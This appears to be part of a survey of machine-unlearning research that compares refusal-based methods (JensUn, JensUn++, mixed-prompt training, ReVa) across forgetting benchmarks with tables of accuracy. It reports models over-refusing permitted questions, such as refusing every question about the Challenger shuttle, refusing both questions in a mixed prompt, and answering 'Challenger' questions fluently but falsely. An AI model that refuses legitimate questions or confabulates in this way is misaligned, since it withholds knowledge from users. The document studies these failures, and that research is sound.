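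The team first trained models on a reduced dataset that followed the design of the earlier one. It contained direct questions about the Challenger disaster to forget and questions from tiers 1 to 5 to retain. It did not include same-form questions, shared-word questions or anything about the shuttle outside the disaster. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3.2 before unlearning, after JensUn and after JensUn++, the team's revised method.

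| Retained questions | Before | JensUn | JensUn++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same form | 36 | 24 | 36 |
| Shared word | 70 | 64 | 70 |
| Tier 0 (the shuttle itself) | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiers 1 to 5 | 36 | 36 | 32 |
| Tiers 6 to 15 | 48 | 43 | 43 |
| General knowledge | 86 | 88 | 87 |

JensUn lost a third of its correct answers on same-form questions but only about a tenth on shared-word questions. This supports Chang and Lee's finding that the form of a question can spread the damage. But both methods lost every correct answer about the shuttle itself, and form and shared words can't explain all of JensUn++'s losses there. The original model correctly gave 1983 as the year of the shuttle's first flight, while the JensUn++ model replied that it was unable to verify the information. The JensUn++ model had learned to refuse questions about the shuttle because no training example showed that it should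 refuse only those about the disaster.

A refusal count could miss some of the damage in the replies to shared-word questions. Of the JensUn model's replies to ten such questions containing "Challenger", six included "No". One reply only repeated "No", but others were fluent and false. Asked which Royal Navy ship gave Challenger Deep its name, the model answered that it had no name and was named after the lowest point in the ocean. Asked which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger", it said that no letter does. The model seems to have started with the first word of "No idea" and then completed a different sentence. When the team wrote "challenger" in lowercase, only two of the ten replies included "No", so capitalization mattered too.

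### Training on every side of the boundary

SUITE's full training corpus covers every kind of retained question. For each topic, it has 75 same-form questions, 50 shared-word questions, 50 general-knowledge questions and 25 from each tier up to 10. The team kept a separate set of questions for testing and left tiers 11 to 15 out of training, so the test covers new facts and some new subjects.

The corpus pairs every retained question with a forget question in the same format, so the model can't use the format to decide when to refuse. For example, if the forget question is a fill-in-the-blank sentence, the retained one is too. Each same-form question is also paired with the exact wording it was made from.

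JensUn++ keeps JensUn's divergence but changes how it teaches the refusal:

- **A natural refusal.** The team asked each original model about things it couldn't know, such as the currency of an invented country, and used its own reply as the refusal target, with "Unfortunately" in front.
- **More weight on the first token.** Half the weight of each loss goes to the first token of the reply, because a model that starts wrongly rarely gets back to the right answer.
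- **Late refusals.** In half of the forget examples, the model sees the beginning of the true answer and must switch to the refusal.
- **Balanced losses.** The program rescales the forget loss during training so that its push stays in proportion to that of the retain loss.
- **Refusals as context.** Some retained training questions follow a forget question that has already received a refusal, so the model practices answering after a refusal.

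The balancing step addresses the mismatch in strength between the two losses. If the forget loss pushes on the token scores with a strength of 10 and the retain loss with a strength of 0.5, the program multiplies the forget loss by 0.5/10 to make them equal. In the main Llama setting, it then multiplies the forget loss by 0.33, so the push to refuse is a third as strong as the push to preserve retained outputs. The scaling starts once the retained outputs have begun to drift, because the retain push is almost zero before then.

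After JensUn++ training on the full corpus, the model answered 36% of the held-out questions about the shuttle correctly, compared with 44% before unlearning and 0% after training on the reduced dataset. The full corpus most likely did better than the reduced one because it includes tier 0, although the team also changed other parts of the data.

Peleg and colleagues then made three models forget all four topics, one after another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on held-out questions. Ministral 3 is a small model from the French company Mistral.

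| Model | Version | Same form | Shared word | Tier 0 | Tiers 11 to 15 | All retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Before | 38.5 | 64.0 | 44.0 | 57.2 | 53.2 |
| | JensUn | 34.8 | 60.5 | 25.3 | 53.0 | 50.0 |
| | JensUn++ | 38.5 | 63.5 | 38.7 | 54.6 | 51.6 |
| Ministral 3 (3B) | Before | 33.5 | 63.5 | 38.7 | 58.8 | 53.1 |
| | JensUn | 30.0 | 55.0 | 24.0 | 49.6 | 47.9 |
| | JensUn++ | 33.5 | 65.5 | 29.3 | 53.0 | 50.1 |
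| Qwen3.5 (9B) | Before | 33.5 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| | JensUn | 33.5 | 72.0 | 38.7 | 54.6 | 52.5 |
| | JensUn++ | 31.5 | 63.0 | 37.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |

JensUn++ lost at most 3 points overall and almost nothing on same-form and shared-word questions. The largest losses were in tier 0, at 5.3 points for Llama, 9.4 for Ministral and 2.7 for Qwen. The models revealed only 3% of the facts they were meant to forget, even though a single revealing reply to any wording of a question counted as a failure.

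JensUn retained slightly more knowledge overall than JensUn++ with Qwen. When the models had to forget all four topics at once, JensUn matched or slightly beat JensUn++ on tier 0 with all three models. Those differences amount to one or two questions. JensUn++ has a clearer advantage on tier 0 only when the two smaller models forget one topic at a time.

These are accuracy figures, so they don't show how many of the errors were refusals. The published replies include both over-abstention and harmless refusals. The Llama model trained with JensUn++ refused to name the friend who traveled to India with Steve Jobs, although the original model had done so correctly. It also refused to say what material covered the shuttle's nose cap, but the original model had answered that question wrongly.

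### Which parts of the training helped

The team had Llama unlearn the Challenger disaster, removing parts of the corpus and the method one at a time. With the full method, the model answered 50.5% of retained questions correctly, close to the 51.1% before unlearning. Removing the same-form questions from the corpus lowered this to 48.5%, but accuracy on same-form questions fell only from 32% to 30%, and more of the drop came from related subjects. Removing the shared-word questions raised accuracy on held-out shared-word questions from 62% to 68%. The team suggests that shared-word questions are unnecessary in the corpus because questions about the shuttle also contain the word "Challenger".

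Pairing related forget and retained questions made a similar difference. With random pairs, overall accuracy fell from 50.5% to 48.0% for JensUn++ and from 49.1% to 46.9% for JensUn, and JensUn also forgot less. Bushipaka and colleagues had found that related pairs improved forgetting under DPO without changing retained knowledge, so there is some agreement that pairing helps. But differences of about two points are too small to rank the individual parts with confidence.

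The late refusals had almost no effect on retained knowledge, but without them the model still revealed, in at least one wording, 48% of the facts it was meant to forget.

### Two questions in one prompt

Every retained question in these tests stood alone or followed short example questions with their answers. In *SEPS*, released in May 2025, Jeung and colleagues put two numbered questions into one prompt and asked the model to answer both. They tested Llama 2 with questions about TOFU's fictitious authors.

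When a prompt combined two questions, models trained to refuse did badly on the second, even when both were about authors they should remember. After the models had been trained to forget two authors, another language model scored how much of each correct answer their replies contained. The second of two questions about authors to be remembered scored lower than a question about an author to be forgotten asked alone. When both questions were about authors to be forgotten, the replies contained more of the first answer than when that question was asked alone.

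Jeung and colleagues attribute both failures to training on one question at a time. A model trained only to give one answer or one refusal per prompt doesn't learn to decide separately on each question. A model could score low on the second question by refusing it or by stopping after its first answer, so the score doesn't measure refusals alone.

The failures are clearer when a prompt combines a forget question with a retained one. The refusal-trained models usually refused both if the forget question came first, but if the retained question came first, most of them correctly answered it and refused only the forget question.

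The team summarized these results in a *separability score*, which is the average score on retained questions in mixed prompts, over both orders, minus the average score on forget questions, with a minimum of zero. Suppose a refusal scores zero, and a model handles the first question correctly but always refuses the second. The retained question would score 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, and the forget question would score 0 in both orders, so the separability would be 0.5.

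| Training | 2 authors forgotten | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal fine-tuning, ordinary retain loss | 0.201 | 0.002 | 0.073 |
| DPO, ordinary retain loss | 0.158 | 0.017 | 0.091 |
| Refusal fine-tuning, AP loss | 0.279 | 0.150 | 0.149 |

The AP loss, which penalizes refusals on retained questions, gave the best result at every size. But at ten authors it scored only 0.150, while the same model had a utility of 0.660 on single questions. The protection evidently carries over poorly from single questions to combined ones.

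The remedy is to train on prompts that combine a forget question with a retained one, in both orders. The target reply refuses the forget question and answers the retained one. The model learns through ordinary supervised training, with no special penalty on refusals. After forgetting two authors, it had a separability of 0.550, about twice the AP model's.

The team then tried 180 longer prompts with one, two or four questions of each kind. Most of the other models tended to answer everything or refuse everything. The model trained on mixed prompts still distinguished the two kinds in prompts with up to eight questions, although it had trained on only two at a time. It scored slightly lower than the AP model on single questions, so a developer might want to train on both single and mixed prompts. JensUn++ uses a related idea, placing refused questions before retained ones, but Peleg and colleagues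 reported no test with several questions to answer at once.

### Consistency on what the model should still know

A model can refuse a question while retaining the knowledge to answer it, and it can retract an answer it has given. In May 2026, Gu and colleagues trained models to forget hazardous biology, then tested whether this unlearning made them less reliable on general tasks. One measure, the *agreement rate*, is the share of commonsense questions on which a model gives an answer and then confirms it when asked to check. The other, *misleading robustness*, is the share of reasoning problems that the model gets right despite worked examples designed to mislead it.

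The team applied refusal training with the AP loss to a model after RMU had removed its biology knowledge. They compared this with their own method, ReVa, which moves the model's activations on forget questions toward the pattern they have when the model refuses. The table also includes BLUR and ME+GD, which, like RMU, remove knowledge by randomizing what the model computes or outputs on the forget set.

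| Model | Agreement rate | Misleading robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 87.9% | 53.4% |
| RMU | 89.6% | 51.6% |
| BLUR | 89.0% | 56.6% |
| ME+GD | 91.5% | 46.8% |
| RMU, then refusal training with AP | 83.0% | 67.5% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 91.0% | 71.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 95.4% | 66.9% |

Refusal training with AP lowered the agreement rate by 6.6 points compared with RMU alone, to the lowest value in the table. The model trained with ReVa refused about as many biology questions when first asked (61% compared with 63%), but its agreement rate rose slightly. Teaching a model to refuse therefore doesn't have to make it less consistent elsewhere. The AP model may have become more likely to refuse to confirm its own answers, but the agreement rate doesn't distinguish these refusals from cases where the model rejected its earlier answer.

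Misleading robustness, by contrast, rose by about 16 points with AP and 20 with ReVa. Commonsense questions and reasoning problems also have little to do with hazardous biology, so neither measure shows whether the AP model would refuse harmless biology questions, where over-abstention is more likely.
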